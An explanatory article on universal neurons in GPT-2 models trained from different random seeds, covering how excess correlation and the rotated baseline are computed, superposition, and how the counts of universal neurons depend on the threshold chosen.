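# Universal neurons in GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds

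## GPT-2 neurons, random seeds and the idea of universality

Universal neurons are single units of a neural network that reappear, with much the same behaviour, in other networks trained from different random seeds. A random seed is the number that fixes the random choices of a training run, such as the network's starting weights. Two networks can share their design and training text and differ only in this number. Most neurons in GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019, are not universal. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared every neuron of one model with every neuron of four others trained from different seeds, and found that only about 1 to 5 percent had a close counterpart. Those few usually had a clear interpretation.

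A neuron counts as universal in that work if it has a high excess correlation, which is roughly how much more closely it matches its best counterpart in another model than it matches random mixtures of that model's neurons. The paper appeared as a preprint in January 2024, and a revised version appeared in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in June 2024. Both versions have the same definitions, models and counts.

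The question of universality comes from mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to reverse engineer the computations inside trained networks. This work is slow, and much of it deals with one model at a time. A careful study of one model carries over to others if networks keep learning the same parts. Gurnee and colleagues argue that if every training run produces different parts, researchers would do better to build automated methods than to analyze individual models by hand.

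### What a neuron reads and writes

GPT-2 predicts the next token of a text. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the small version, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named the running vector at each token the "residual stream" in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer "reads" from the stream by computing something from the current sum, and "writes" to it by adding the result. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

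Two kinds of layer alternate in the stack. Attention layers move information from one token's residual stream to another's. Feed-forward layers, or multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), work on each token separately, and the neurons are in these. If x is the residual stream at one token, after a normalising step that puts it on a standard scale, the output of a feed-forward layer is

MLP(x) = W_out σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

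Here W_in and W_out are matrices of learned weights, b_in and b_out are learned vectors of constants, and σ is a nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. The formula is easier to follow for one neuron at a time. Neuron j owns one row of W_in, its input weights w_in, and one entry of b_in, its bias. It also owns one column of W_out, its output weights w_out. For each token, three things happen:

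1. The neuron computes its pre-activation, z = w_in · x + b_in. This is large when x points in a similar direction to the input weights.
2. The function σ turns the pre-activation into the activation, a = σ(z).
3. The neuron adds a × w_out to the residual stream.

The layer's output is the sum of these contributions over all its neurons, plus the constant b_out. In GPT-2 the function σ is the GeLU, σ(z) = zΦ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. It leaves large positive values almost unchanged and maps large negative values to nearly zero. For example, a pre-activation of 3 gives about 2.996, and one of −3 gives about −0.004.

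A neuron in GPT-2 small has 768 input weights, a bias and 768 output weights, or 1,537 numbers in total. The input weights and bias determine which tokens the neuron is active on, and the output weights determine how it affects the rest of the computation when it is active. Suppose the residual stream tends to point in a certain direction whenever the text is French. A neuron with input weights along that direction and a negative bias would be active in French passages and nearly inactive elsewhere, and its output weights might then raise the probability of French words.

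### Why a counterpart has to be searched for

The numbering of neurons within a feed-forward layer is arbitrary. If neurons 5 and 900 swap places, each keeping its input weights, bias and output weights, the layer adds up the same contributions in a different order and the network behaves exactly as before. A layer of 3,072 neurons has 3,072! (3,072 factorial) equivalent orderings. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) used this symmetry to merge separately trained networks by reordering the units of one to match those of the other. Because the starting weights are random, there is no reason to expect neurons with the same function to end up at the same position in different models. Neuron 5 in one model has no special relation to neuron 5 in another, so researchers have to search for its counterpart, if it has one.

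Comparing weights directly would not find it either. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing what the model does. The 768 numbers in a neuron's input vector therefore need not correspond to the 768 numbers in another model's. Activations are easier to compare. If two models process the same text, each neuron produces one activation per token, so a researcher can check whether two neurons are active on the same tokens.

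Unlike the coordinates of the residual stream, the neurons of a layer can't be freely rotated. The function σ acts on each neuron separately, so replacing the neurons with mixtures of them changes the result. This is one reason to look for meaning in single neurons rather than in single coordinates of the residual stream, though it doesn't guarantee that training gives the neurons any meaning.

### Features, polysemanticity and superposition

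Interpretability researchers use "feature" to mean a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is French" or "this part of the image is a curve". In *Zoom In*, an essay on image-recognition networks, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that features correspond to directions in a layer's activation space, meaning weighted combinations of neurons. A single neuron is the simplest such direction. A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one feature and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones.

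Olah and colleagues give the example of a polysemantic neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. When they generated images to excite it, they got whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, not a subtler property that cats and cars might share. Language models have such neurons too. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes a kind of neuron that is active for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. Polysemantic neurons make a network much harder to analyze. Olah and colleagues note that if a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

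The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading them over shared neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) observes that once features outnumber neurons, there can't be a separate neuron for each, so some neurons have to respond to several features. Olah and colleagues saw something like this in InceptionV1, where one layer had a clean car detector and the next layer spread the car feature over several neurons that mostly detected dogs.

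Superposition works because most features are absent most of the time. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. Only two directions can be perpendicular in two dimensions, but five can fit evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. If one feature is active with strength 1, a reading along either neighbouring direction gives a false signal of cos 72°, about 0.31, and a reading along either of the two far directions gives about −0.81. A nonlinear function that sets negative values to zero removes the −0.81, and a small negative bias removes the 0.31. The scheme fails when several features are active at once, but this seldom happens if the features are rare. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension, so high-dimensional spaces have room for far more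 features.

*Toy Models of Superposition* reports that some neurons matched clean features in the models its team had studied, but that this seemed to be rare in large language models. This matters for comparisons across seeds because two networks may represent the same feature but spread it over different sets of neurons, in which case no single neuron in one will match a single neuron in the other. Gurnee and colleagues started from the hunch that a neuron with a match in another network is more likely to be monosemantic.

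### The universality hypothesis

The idea that separate networks learn the same things is older than the work on language models. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four image classifiers from different random starting weights and matched each unit to the most correlated unit in the same layer of another network. In the first layer, the correlations ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3, so only some units had a close counterpart. Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023), in *Rosetta Neurons*, extended the search to eight vision models with different designs and training tasks. They kept only pairs in which each unit was among the other's five closest matches, and typically found around 50 shared concepts.

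Between those two papers, Olah and colleagues turned the idea into a general hypothesis. They made three claims, which they called speculative: features are the basic units of neural networks, weights connect features into circuits, and "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." The third claim is the universality hypothesis. If its strongest form is true, researchers could catalogue features once, in something like a periodic table, and then look them up in each new model. Olah and colleagues wrote that if the hypothesis is mostly false, the field would have to focus on a few models of particular importance to society and hope that those models stop changing every year.

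They acknowledged that their evidence was thin. They had seen two kinds of low-level detector, one for curves and one for boundaries between coarse and fine patterns, in four image-recognition architectures: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. They also warned that correlated features aren't necessarily the same feature. A detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies, for example, would be active on many of the same images. The warning also applies to the 2024 study of GPT-2, which matches neurons by correlation, although it used 100 million tokens of text, enough that many pairs of related but different neurons could be active on different tokens.

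"The same" can mean several things here, and Gurnee and colleagues distinguish four.

- Functional universality concerns inputs and outputs. Two language models have it if they make the same next-token predictions.
- Algorithmic universality concerns the steps in between. One can ask, for example, whether every transformer (the type of network to which GPT-2 belongs) that learns to sort strings of text ends up using the same sorting procedure.
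- Representational universality concerns the information a network holds, in whatever form. Perhaps every language model represents how far into the text a token stands.
- Implementation universality concerns individual components, and whether they do the same specialised job in different models. An example is a "French neuron", active on French text, of the kind that Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) described in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, a search for over 100 features in seven language models.

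Each of these kinds of universality comes in degrees, and a pair of networks can have one without another. For instance, both networks might track a token's position, one with a single neuron and the other with a pattern across fifty. The 2024 paper tests implementation universality at the level of single neurons. This test is demanding, so a failure to find matching neurons is little evidence about whether the networks hold the same information. But finding a match also shows a limited form of functional universality, because if two neurons are active on the same inputs, the parts of the networks that lead up to them compute the same function.

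### Why seeds, and which models

Networks can differ not only in their seed but also in size, design, training method, and the amount, order and content of their training data. Gurnee and colleagues assume that a new seed is the smallest of these changes. They chose the conditions most favourable to universality so that the share of matching neurons would set a rough upper limit on the share to expect when more than the seed changes.

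The assumption seems reasonable for networks trained from scratch. It is less convincing for fine-tuning, which trains a finished network further, because light fine-tuning would probably change most neurons only slightly. The limit also applies to the overall share of neurons, not to each neuron. Some neurons match even between models that differ much more. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) pairs neurons across separately developed language models, including GPT-2, Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5.

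Studying the effect of seeds requires several complete training runs of the same model, which few groups pay for. The 2024 paper uses GPT-2 replications from the Mistral project (unrelated to the French AI company) at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (Stanford CRFM, 2021). The center trained five small and five medium models, each from a different seed, for 400,000 steps on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. Gurnee and colleagues label the five runs of each size a to e and look for counterparts of model a's neurons in the other four. They repeat the comparison on Pythia-160M, an EleutherAI model about as large as GPT-2 small but trained on a different dataset, the Pile.

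| | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 24 | 12 |
| Width of the residual stream | 768 | 1,024 | 768 |
| Neurons per layer | 3,072 | 4,096 | 3,072 |
| Neurons in total | 36,864 | 98,304 | 36,864 |
| Training text | OpenWebText | OpenWebText | The Pile |
| Dropout (share of values randomly zeroed in training) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

Each layer in the table consists of an attention layer and a feed-forward layer, which has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Stanford CRFM gives 124 million parameters for the small model and 355 million for the medium one, while Gurnee and colleagues give 160 million and 410 million. The gap is about the size of one vocabulary matrix (50,257 × 768, or roughly 39 million, in the small model), which GPT-2 uses both to turn tokens into vectors and to turn vectors back into predictions. The larger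 figures most likely count this matrix twice, but the neurons are the same under either count.

Early attempts at the Stanford runs often crashed when numbers in the attention layers grew too large for the 16-bit format, so the team had to rescale those numbers and compute them at higher precision. All the released runs converged, but Stanford CRFM cautioned that many might still have "structural flaws", based on a numerical warning sign in the training logs. Some of the difference between seeds could therefore reflect uneven training as well as chance, though nobody has measured how much.

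All of these models are tiny by current standards, and Gurnee and colleagues say they chose them because training larger ones repeatedly is expensive. Public sets of models trained from different seeds have since grown, but the models are still small. Van der Wal and colleagues (2025) released PolyPythias, 45 new training runs with nine new seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters.

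## How a neuron is scored for universality

Gurnee and colleagues compute the excess correlation of each neuron in model a as follows:

1. Run models a and b on the same 100 million tokens of text, and record the activation of every neuron on every token.
2. Correlate the neuron's activations with those of every neuron in model b, in all layers.
3. Keep the highest correlation.
4. Replace the neurons in each layer of model b with random mixtures of them, and find the highest correlation between the original neuron and any mixture. This value is the rotated baseline.
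5. Subtract the rotated baseline from the highest correlation with a real neuron.
6. Do the same with models c, d and e, and average the four differences.

The neuron counts as universal if the average is above 0.5.

### Activations and correlations

The text comes from the test set of the Pile, a collection that mixes general prose with code, mathematics, medical abstracts and other specialised writing. The GPT-2 models were trained on OpenWebText, so the scores describe how their neurons behave on a somewhat different mix of text from their training data. The difference matters because a correlation depends on the sample. For example, a neuron that is active only on code would hardly vary on a sample of novels, and its correlations there would reflect whatever faint activity remained.

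Gurnee and colleagues cut the text into sequences of 512 tokens, half the length that GPT-2 can process at once. They leave out padding (which fills up short sequences), newlines and the token that marks the start of a sequence. Many of the neurons with the largest weights in GPT-2 medium are active on the start token, which is the same whatever the text, so including it could have produced high correlations unrelated to language.

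The five models split text into the same tokens, so their activations line up token by token. Models from different families often split text differently. To compare such models, *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* averages each neuron's activations between the points in the text where both models have a token boundary.

For neuron i in model a and neuron j in model b, the measure of similarity is the Pearson correlation:

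ρ(i, j) = E[(v_i − μ_i)(v_j − μ_j)] / (s_i s_j)

Here v_i is the activation of neuron i, μ_i and s_i are its mean and standard deviation, and E is the average over all tokens. The correlation is 1 if the two neurons rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 if they have no linear relationship, and −1 if one falls in exact proportion as the other rises. Dividing by the standard deviations removes differences of scale, so a neuron can match another whose activations are ten times larger. Li and colleagues chose correlation for this reason in their study of image classifiers. They also tried mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relationships, and seven of the eight best-matched pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

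Being inactive on the same tokens does little to raise the correlation between two neurons. Suppose each has an activation of 1 on a random 1 percent of tokens and 0 on the rest. Their activations would match on about 98 percent of tokens, but their correlation would be zero. If half of their active tokens coincided, the correlation would be just under 0.5.

The score uses only the highest correlation between neuron i and any neuron in model b, which in GPT-2 medium is the highest of 98,304. A strong negative correlation doesn't count, so a neuron that is active exactly where neuron i is inactive can't be its counterpart.

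### The rotated baseline

Every neuron has a best match, even if no neuron in the other model has the same function. Chance contributes little to the correlation between a neuron and its best match. If the 100 million tokens were independent, two unrelated neurons would typically have a correlation of about 0.0001, positive or negative. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, but even if the sample were equivalent to only 100,000 independent tokens, the typical value would be about 0.003.

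The larger problem is that neurons in a layer share broad patterns. Many might be slightly more active near the start of a text, or on punctuation. A neuron in model a with the same tendency would then correlate with many neurons in model b. Its best match would show that both models represent the property, but not that one particular neuron in model b plays the same role.

The rotated baseline estimates how much of the match comes from such patterns. Let V be the matrix of activations in one layer of model b, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token. Gurnee and colleagues multiply it by a square matrix R of random numbers from a Gaussian distribution. If the layer has n neurons, row k of the product is

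(RV)_k = R_k1 v_1 + R_k2 v_2 + ... + R_kn v_n

Each mixture combines all the neurons in the layer, with random positive and negative weights. There are as many mixtures as neurons, so searching for the best mixture covers as many candidates as searching for the best neuron. The weights come from a large Gaussian matrix, whose rows are nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length, so multiplying the layer's activations by it approximately rotates the activation space. One could in principle reverse the multiplication, so the mixtures together hold the same information as the neurons, but no mixture corresponds to a single neuron.

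Consider an idealised layer of 4,096 neurons that contains one exact copy of neuron i, with the others unrelated to it and to each other. The copy has a correlation of 1 with neuron i. Each mixture combines all 4,096 neurons, so its correlation with neuron i is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016, and the highest among the 4,096 mixtures is about 0.06. Subtracting 0.06 from 1 leaves 0.94, so a neuron with a real counterpart keeps almost all of its correlation.

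A pattern that runs through the whole layer gives a very different result. Suppose neuron i follows such a pattern exactly, and the pattern makes up half the variance of every neuron in the layer, while independent noise makes up the other half. Each neuron then correlates with neuron i at about 0.71. Some mixtures correlate more strongly, because the noise of different neurons partly cancels out when their weights happen to have mostly the same sign. The best of 4,096 mixtures reaches about 0.96, so the excess correlation is negative even though neuron i has thousands of fairly good matches.

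*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* uses a simpler control in one test, shuffling the tokens of one model before computing the correlations. Shuffling destroys all shared responses to the text, so it measures only how many matches would arise from chance and from the shape of the neurons' distributions. The rotated baseline is stricter because it keeps the shared responses and removes only the special role of single neurons. Its value also depends on model size, which complicates comparisons between models of different sizes.

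### Why the choice of axes could matter

The baseline also tests whether the neurons are meaningful axes. The nonlinear function gives a feed-forward layer what *Toy Models of Superposition* calls a "privileged basis", meaning that features have a reason to line up with single neurons, though they may not do so.

Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work on this question, *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (Brown, Vyas and Bansal, 2023). That paper starts from a two-layer network without nonlinear functions, f(x) = W_2 W_1 x. Rotating the first layer's output with any rotation matrix O and undoing the rotation in the second layer leaves the network's output unchanged, since W_2 O⁻¹ O W_1 x = W_2 W_1 x. A single neuron in such a network could therefore stand for anything, and its activations would carry no special meaning.

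To test whether the same is true of nonlinear networks, Brown and colleagues took an image classifier with 92 percent accuracy and randomly rotated the first layer's pre-activations. They froze that layer, retrained all the later ones, and then repeated the procedure layer by layer. Retraining could not make up for the rotations. The error rose about as much as it did when they gave the same layers random, untrained weights, so the directions of individual neurons mattered.

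Brown and colleagues then compared networks trained from different seeds, using the one-to-one pairing of neurons that gave the best overall match. The match was far from perfect and hardly improved in wider networks. In all but the narrowest networks, it was lower than the match between two untrained networks. They concluded that a network needs a suitable set of axes, but that no single set is required.

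*Soft Matching Distance* (2023) reports a more positive result for image classifiers that differed only in their seed. Their neurons aligned significantly better in the original axes than in arbitrary ones, and the alignment fell gradually as the rotation increased. These findings are compatible because two trained networks can match less well than two untrained ones and still match better than they would after a rotation. Gurnee and colleagues' score uses the comparison with rotated axes, so a positive excess correlation is evidence that the neuron itself matters, but it doesn't show that training made the two networks more alike.

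### The formula and a worked example

Write best(i, m) for the highest correlation between neuron i and any neuron of model m, and base(i, m) for the highest correlation between neuron i and any of the random mixtures from model m. The excess correlation is then

excess(i) = ¼ Σ_m [best(i, m) − base(i, m)]

where the sum runs over models b, c, d and e. The table applies the formula to four neurons. All the numbers in it are invented for illustration.

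| Invented neuron | b | c | d | e | Mean best match | Mean baseline | Excess | Universal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good matches everywhere | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.59 | Yes |
| Weak matches everywhere | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.24 | No |
| Good matches, high baseline | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.39 | No |
| No counterpart in model e | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.725 | 0.20 | 0.525 | Yes |

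The neuron with good matches and a high baseline fails, although its matches are as good on average as those of the neuron in the top row. Random mixtures of neurons correlate with it at 0.40, so much of its agreement with other models doesn't depend on any single neuron.

The neuron in the bottom row counts as universal even though its best match in model e is no better than the baseline, because its excellent matches in the other three models raise the average above 0.5. "Universal" therefore means a high average over four models, and doesn't guarantee a counterpart in each. Such uneven matches are uncommon. Among the universal neurons of GPT-2 medium, the gap between the best and worst of the four matches averages 0.105, so at most 15 percent of them could have a gap as wide as the 0.7 in the table.

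*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) scores the same small Stanford models but avoids the problem by applying the threshold of 0.5 to each pair of models separately instead of averaging. This gives four sets of universal neurons for model a, one for each comparison. The neuron in the bottom row would be universal with respect to b, c and d, but not e. The paper also uses only 5 million tokens, which makes the scores of rarely active neurons less certain. A neuron active on one token in a million would be active on about 100 tokens of the larger sample and about 5 of the smaller one.

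Gurnee and colleagues say there is "no principled threshold" for calling a neuron universal, and the number of universal neurons depends heavily on the threshold chosen.

### What a threshold of 0.5 requires

A simple model of polysemantic neurons helps to interpret the number. Suppose neuron x in one model responds to features f and g, and neuron y in another model responds to f and h:

x = f + g and y = f + h

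Let the three features be independent and equally strong, each with variance 1. The covariance of x and y comes only from the feature they share, so it is 1. Each neuron has a variance of 2. The correlation is therefore

ρ(x, y) = 1 / (√2 × √2) = 0.5

Two neurons that share one of two equally strong features correlate at 0.5. This isn't enough to make them universal, because the 0.5 threshold applies after the baseline is subtracted. With a baseline of 0.20, the best match has to average more than 0.70, and this pair exceeds the baseline by only 0.30.

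If a shared feature accounts for a fraction p of the variance of one neuron's activation x and a fraction q of the variance of another's activation y, and everything else is independent, the correlation between x and y is √(pq). When the fractions are equal, a correlation of 0.70 means that 70 percent of each neuron's variance comes from the shared feature. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* also describes a neuron's activation as a shared feature plus interference from other features. It treats the interference as nearly uncorrelated between models because there are very many ways to mix the weaker features, and each model is likely to end up with a different mix.

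The formula also shows that a polysemantic neuron can pass. Suppose x responds equally to two features, and each of the other models has a neuron that responds to only one of them. Then p is 0.5, q is 1, and the correlation is about 0.71. With a baseline of 0.20, the excess is 0.51, just above the threshold.

Features in real text are often correlated, which makes it easier for a neuron to pass. If g and h in the example above have a correlation of 0.4, as two related topics might, the correlation between x and y rises from 0.5 to 0.7.

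Strong activations also affect the correlation much more than weak ones, because variance depends on squared deviations. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 10 on one token in a thousand, always the same word, and an activation of 1 on another 2 percent of tokens for an unrelated reason. The word accounts for about 84 percent of the neuron's variance. A neuron in another model with the same strong response but a different weak one would correlate with it at about 0.84, even though the two disagree on most of the tokens where either is active. A high score is therefore good evidence about what a neuron responds to most strongly, but weaker evidence about the rest of its behaviour.

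### Computing the correlations

The calculation is simple but involves a lot of data. GPT-2 medium has 98,304 neurons, so two models produce about 20 trillion activations on 100 million tokens. At 2 bytes each, these would take up about 39 terabytes. Storing that much is possible but inconvenient, so Gurnee and colleagues used a streaming algorithm, which processes the text in small portions and keeps only running totals. Both versions of their paper give the storage requirement as 36 petabytes, but this looks like a slip in the unit, since 39 terabytes is about 36 tebibytes, the binary unit that computers often use.

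The algorithm relies on another way to write the Pearson correlation. If x and y are the activations of two neurons over n tokens, with means x̄ and ȳ, then

ρ = (Σxy − n x̄ ȳ) / (√(Σx² − n x̄²) × √(Σy² − n ȳ²))

Every quantity on the right follows from a sum over tokens, so it can grow as new text comes in. For each portion of text, the program runs both models, updates the following totals and then discards the activations:

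- the mean activation of each neuron in both models;
- the sum of squared activations of each neuron in both models;
- the sum of products xy for every pair of neurons, one from each model.

The means and sums of squares are four lists of 98,304 numbers. The products are a 98,304 × 98,304 matrix with about 9.7 billion entries, which takes about 39 gigabytes at 4 bytes per entry. This is a thousandth of the space needed for the activations. The correlations are the same, apart from rounding, because the formula uses only these totals.

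Streaming reduces the storage needed but not the amount of arithmetic. Each token adds one product to each of the 9.7 billion entries, for a total of about 10¹⁸ multiplications per pair of models. Running GPT-2 medium takes about 355 million multiplications per token, roughly one per parameter, so comparing the neurons of two models takes about 14 times as much arithmetic as running both models. The full experiment has four such pairs, and repeating the procedure on the random mixtures would roughly double the arithmetic.

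The amount of computation grows with the number of tokens times the number of neurons in each model, so it quadruples when both models have twice as many neurons. Comparing two GPT-2 small models, with 36,864 neurons each, requires a matrix of 1.4 billion entries. The largest models in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* have about 2 million neurons, so the full matrix for two of them would have about 4 trillion entries. That paper uses about 10 million tokens, computes the correlations in blocks and keeps only each neuron's best candidates to avoid storing the full matrix. For larger models, Gurnee and colleagues instead suggest comparing neurons only between adjacent layers, since the best matches tend to be at similar depths.

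### What the score does not require

Two neurons of model a can have the same best match in model b. Li and colleagues call a pairing that allows this a semi-matching, and one that gives every unit its own partner a matching. They found that the two methods usually agreed on units with high correlations, but that requiring unique partners often produced very poor pairs. They suggest that one network may devote six units to faces and another only five. A one-to-one matching would give the sixth unit an almost unrelated partner, while a semi-matching lets it share one of the five.

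Letting neurons share a best match suits GPT-2, where several neurons in one model often respond to the same word or part of a word. It also means that the number of universal neurons isn't the number of distinct features the models share. If model a has four near-duplicates for a word and each of the other models has one neuron for it, all four can count as universal. The match also doesn't have to be mutual, although it does for the Rosetta neurons in later work. Neuron i's best match in model b may correlate better with another neuron in model a.

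Choosing a neuron's partner and measuring their correlation on the same text could inflate the result. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) guards against this in its version of semi-matching by choosing each unit's partner on one set of inputs and computing the correlation on another. Gurnee and colleagues use the same tokens for both steps, but they use 100 million, so the inflation should be very small except for the most rarely active neurons.

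A neuron's counterpart in another model can be in any layer, unlike in the study by Li and colleagues. A pair with one neuron in layer 3 and the other in layer 5 counts as much as a pair from the same layer.

The score uses only activations, so it doesn't require neurons to have similar weights. Suppose two neurons are both active on French text, but one raises the probability of French words and the other lowers it. Their activations could correlate perfectly even though they have opposite effects on the prediction. Excess correlation measures how much neurons tend to be active on the same text. Finding out how they affect the rest of the network requires separately analyzing their weights or running an experiment that changes their activations.

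A neuron can score low even when the other models have the same feature. If neuron i equals the sum of k independent and equally strong neurons in model b, its correlation with each of them is 1/√k, which is 0.71 for two neurons, 0.58 for three and 0.50 for four. With a baseline of 0.20, neuron i would fail if k is three or more, even though model b's neurons could reproduce it exactly. Li and colleagues looked for such cases in image classifiers by predicting each unit from a small group of units in the other network. Excess correlation misses them because it is computed from only one neuron of the other model at a time.

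## How many neurons pass, and what the count depends on

In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons have an excess correlation above 0.5. That is 1.27 percent, but Gurnee and colleagues give 1.23 percent in both versions of their paper, which would mean about 1,209 neurons. The discrepancy is too small to affect their argument. For Pythia-160M and GPT-2 small they give only percentages, so the counts below are approximations, calculated by multiplying each percentage by the model's number of neurons.

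| Model | Neurons | Universal neurons | Share | Average per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 98,304 | 1,253 | 1.27% | 52 |
| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | about 465 | 1.26% | 39 |
| GPT-2 small | 36,864 | about 1,530 | 4.16% | 128 |

GPT-2 small has more universal neurons than GPT-2 medium, although it has fewer than half as many neurons in total. It also has more than three times as many universal neurons as Pythia-160M, which has the same number of layers and neurons. Gurnee and colleagues called the high figure surprising and suggested that the share of universal neurons might fall as models grow, but they left the question open. The choice of threshold doesn't explain the high figure, because the distribution of excess correlations is almost the same in GPT-2 medium and Pythia-160M but different in GPT-2 small.

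The "1 to 5 percent" in the paper's abstract is the range of these three results, with the upper end rounded up. It is not an error bar, so it doesn't show how much one model's figure might change if someone repeated the measurement. Two of the models are close to 1.3 percent and the other is above 4, and a fourth could easily fall outside the range.

The paper gives no error bar for any single model either. The 100-million-token text sample probably adds little uncertainty. The choice of training runs could matter more, because only the neurons of model a have scores. Using model b as the reference would give a somewhat different count, and the paper doesn't report how different.

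### Agreement between seeds

A neuron could match well in one model by luck and badly in the other three. To check for this, Gurnee and colleagues found each neuron's best match in each of the four models and compared the highest of the four correlations with the lowest. In GPT-2 medium, the gap averages 0.049 for all neurons and 0.105 for universal ones.

The highest and lowest of four draws from a normal distribution differ on average by about two standard deviations, so a gap of 0.105 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.05. For example, a universal neuron with an average correlation of 0.80 might have matches with correlations of 0.75, 0.78, 0.82 and 0.85.

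Universal neurons have fairly even matches partly because one poor match lowers the average that must exceed 0.5 for a neuron to count as universal. The average gap for all neurons isn't affected by this selection, but many neurons have four low correlations, so a small gap between them is unremarkable. An average over 98,304 neurons can also obscure large gaps in a small group. If 1,253 neurons, as many as are universal, had a gap of 0.5, they would add only about 0.006 to the average.

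Plotting every neuron's highest correlation against its lowest gives better evidence, because it would make such a group visible. Gurnee and colleagues did this and saw relatively little variation, which suggests that the seed has only a limited influence on which neurons have counterparts. If each training run instead gave a certain feature its own neuron with a probability of one half, a neuron for that feature in model a would have a counterpart in all four other models only one time in 16, and in some but not all of them 14 times in 16.

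### Matches at similar depth

Best matches cluster at similar depths in the two models, a pattern the paper calls "depth specialization". Gurnee and colleagues searched every layer for matches. For each layer of model a, they computed the share of neurons whose best match lies in each layer of the other model, and averaged the shares over the four models. If depth made no difference, about 4 percent of best matches in GPT-2 medium would fall in the same layer, because it has 24 layers.

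Training puts similar neurons at similar depths in separate runs, although the network's design only partly requires this. A neuron that depends on the results of earlier layers can't be in the first layer. But all layers read from and write to the same residual stream, so a neuron that depends only on the current token could in principle be in any layer.

The calculation includes every neuron in the model, and little more than 1 percent of them are universal. The clustering must therefore come mostly from neurons that fail the test, whose best matches are too weak to count but still cluster by depth in the other model. These neurons may have partial counterparts there. Alternatively, neurons at a given depth may share broad patterns of activity, and the best match may reflect those patterns rather than a specific counterpart. The analysis of depth can't distinguish between these explanations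 because it uses the plain correlations without subtracting the rotated baseline.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that, for larger models, only layers at the same or neighbouring depth be compared. This would avoid most of the comparisons, since two 24-layer models have 576 pairs of layers and only 70 of these are that close.

### The threshold

The threshold of 0.5 is a convention, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. The journal version of their paper adds a curve, not in the preprint, showing the share of neurons that would pass at every threshold. In the first version of their paper, Nandan and colleagues give exact percentages at three thresholds for GPT-2 small after 300,000 of the 400,000 training steps.

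| Threshold | Share of neurons above it | Approximate number of neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 11.33% | 4,177 |
| 0.5 | 5.71% | 2,105 |
| 0.6 | 2.41% | 888 |

Raising the threshold by 0.1 cuts the number of neurons that pass by half or slightly more. Raising it from 0.4 to 0.6 cuts the number by a factor of 4.7, which is more than the factor of 3.3 between the shares of neurons that pass in GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. A percentage of universal neurons therefore means little without the threshold used.

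The steady decline also suggests that scores lie on a continuous scale and that 0.5 is an arbitrary cutoff. If universal neurons were a distinct kind of neuron, scores might form a high cluster and a low one with few neurons in between, and moving the threshold within that gap would hardly change the count. Three thresholds are too few to rule out a narrow gap.

Many neurons score so close to the threshold that the choice of seeds can decide whether they pass. If a neuron's four matches have a standard deviation of about 0.05, as in GPT-2 medium, their average has a standard error of about 0.025. By interpolation from the table, roughly 2 percent of the neurons in GPT-2 small score within 0.025 of the threshold, compared with 5.71 percent above it. Comparing model a with four other seeds could noticeably change which neurons count as universal, even if the total barely changed.

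The finding that most neurons lack a close counterpart is much less sensitive to the threshold. Even at a threshold of 0.4, nearly 89 percent of the neurons in GPT-2 small do not pass.

### Neurons and distinct features

Gurnee and colleagues hoped that the number of universal neurons would approximate the number of independently meaningful neurons in a model. Near-duplicates make this approximation less reliable, and the researchers don't estimate how many distinct features the 1,253 universal neurons of GPT-2 medium represent. They were surprised by how many apparent duplicates they saw, and they mention 105 neurons for the start of a sequence alone.

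These apparent duplicates are seldom exact copies. The authors found very few exact copies when they compared each neuron with the most similar one in its own model, first by input weights and then by output weights. They think this supports two explanations. The neurons may respond to the same common feature but to different rare ones, or they may compute the same feature with independent errors, so that their combined output is more accurate than any single neuron's. If they differ in their rarer features, merging them into one would hide part of what they do, so counting distinct features would need a separate rule.

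### Why 5.71 percent and 4.16 percent are different quantities

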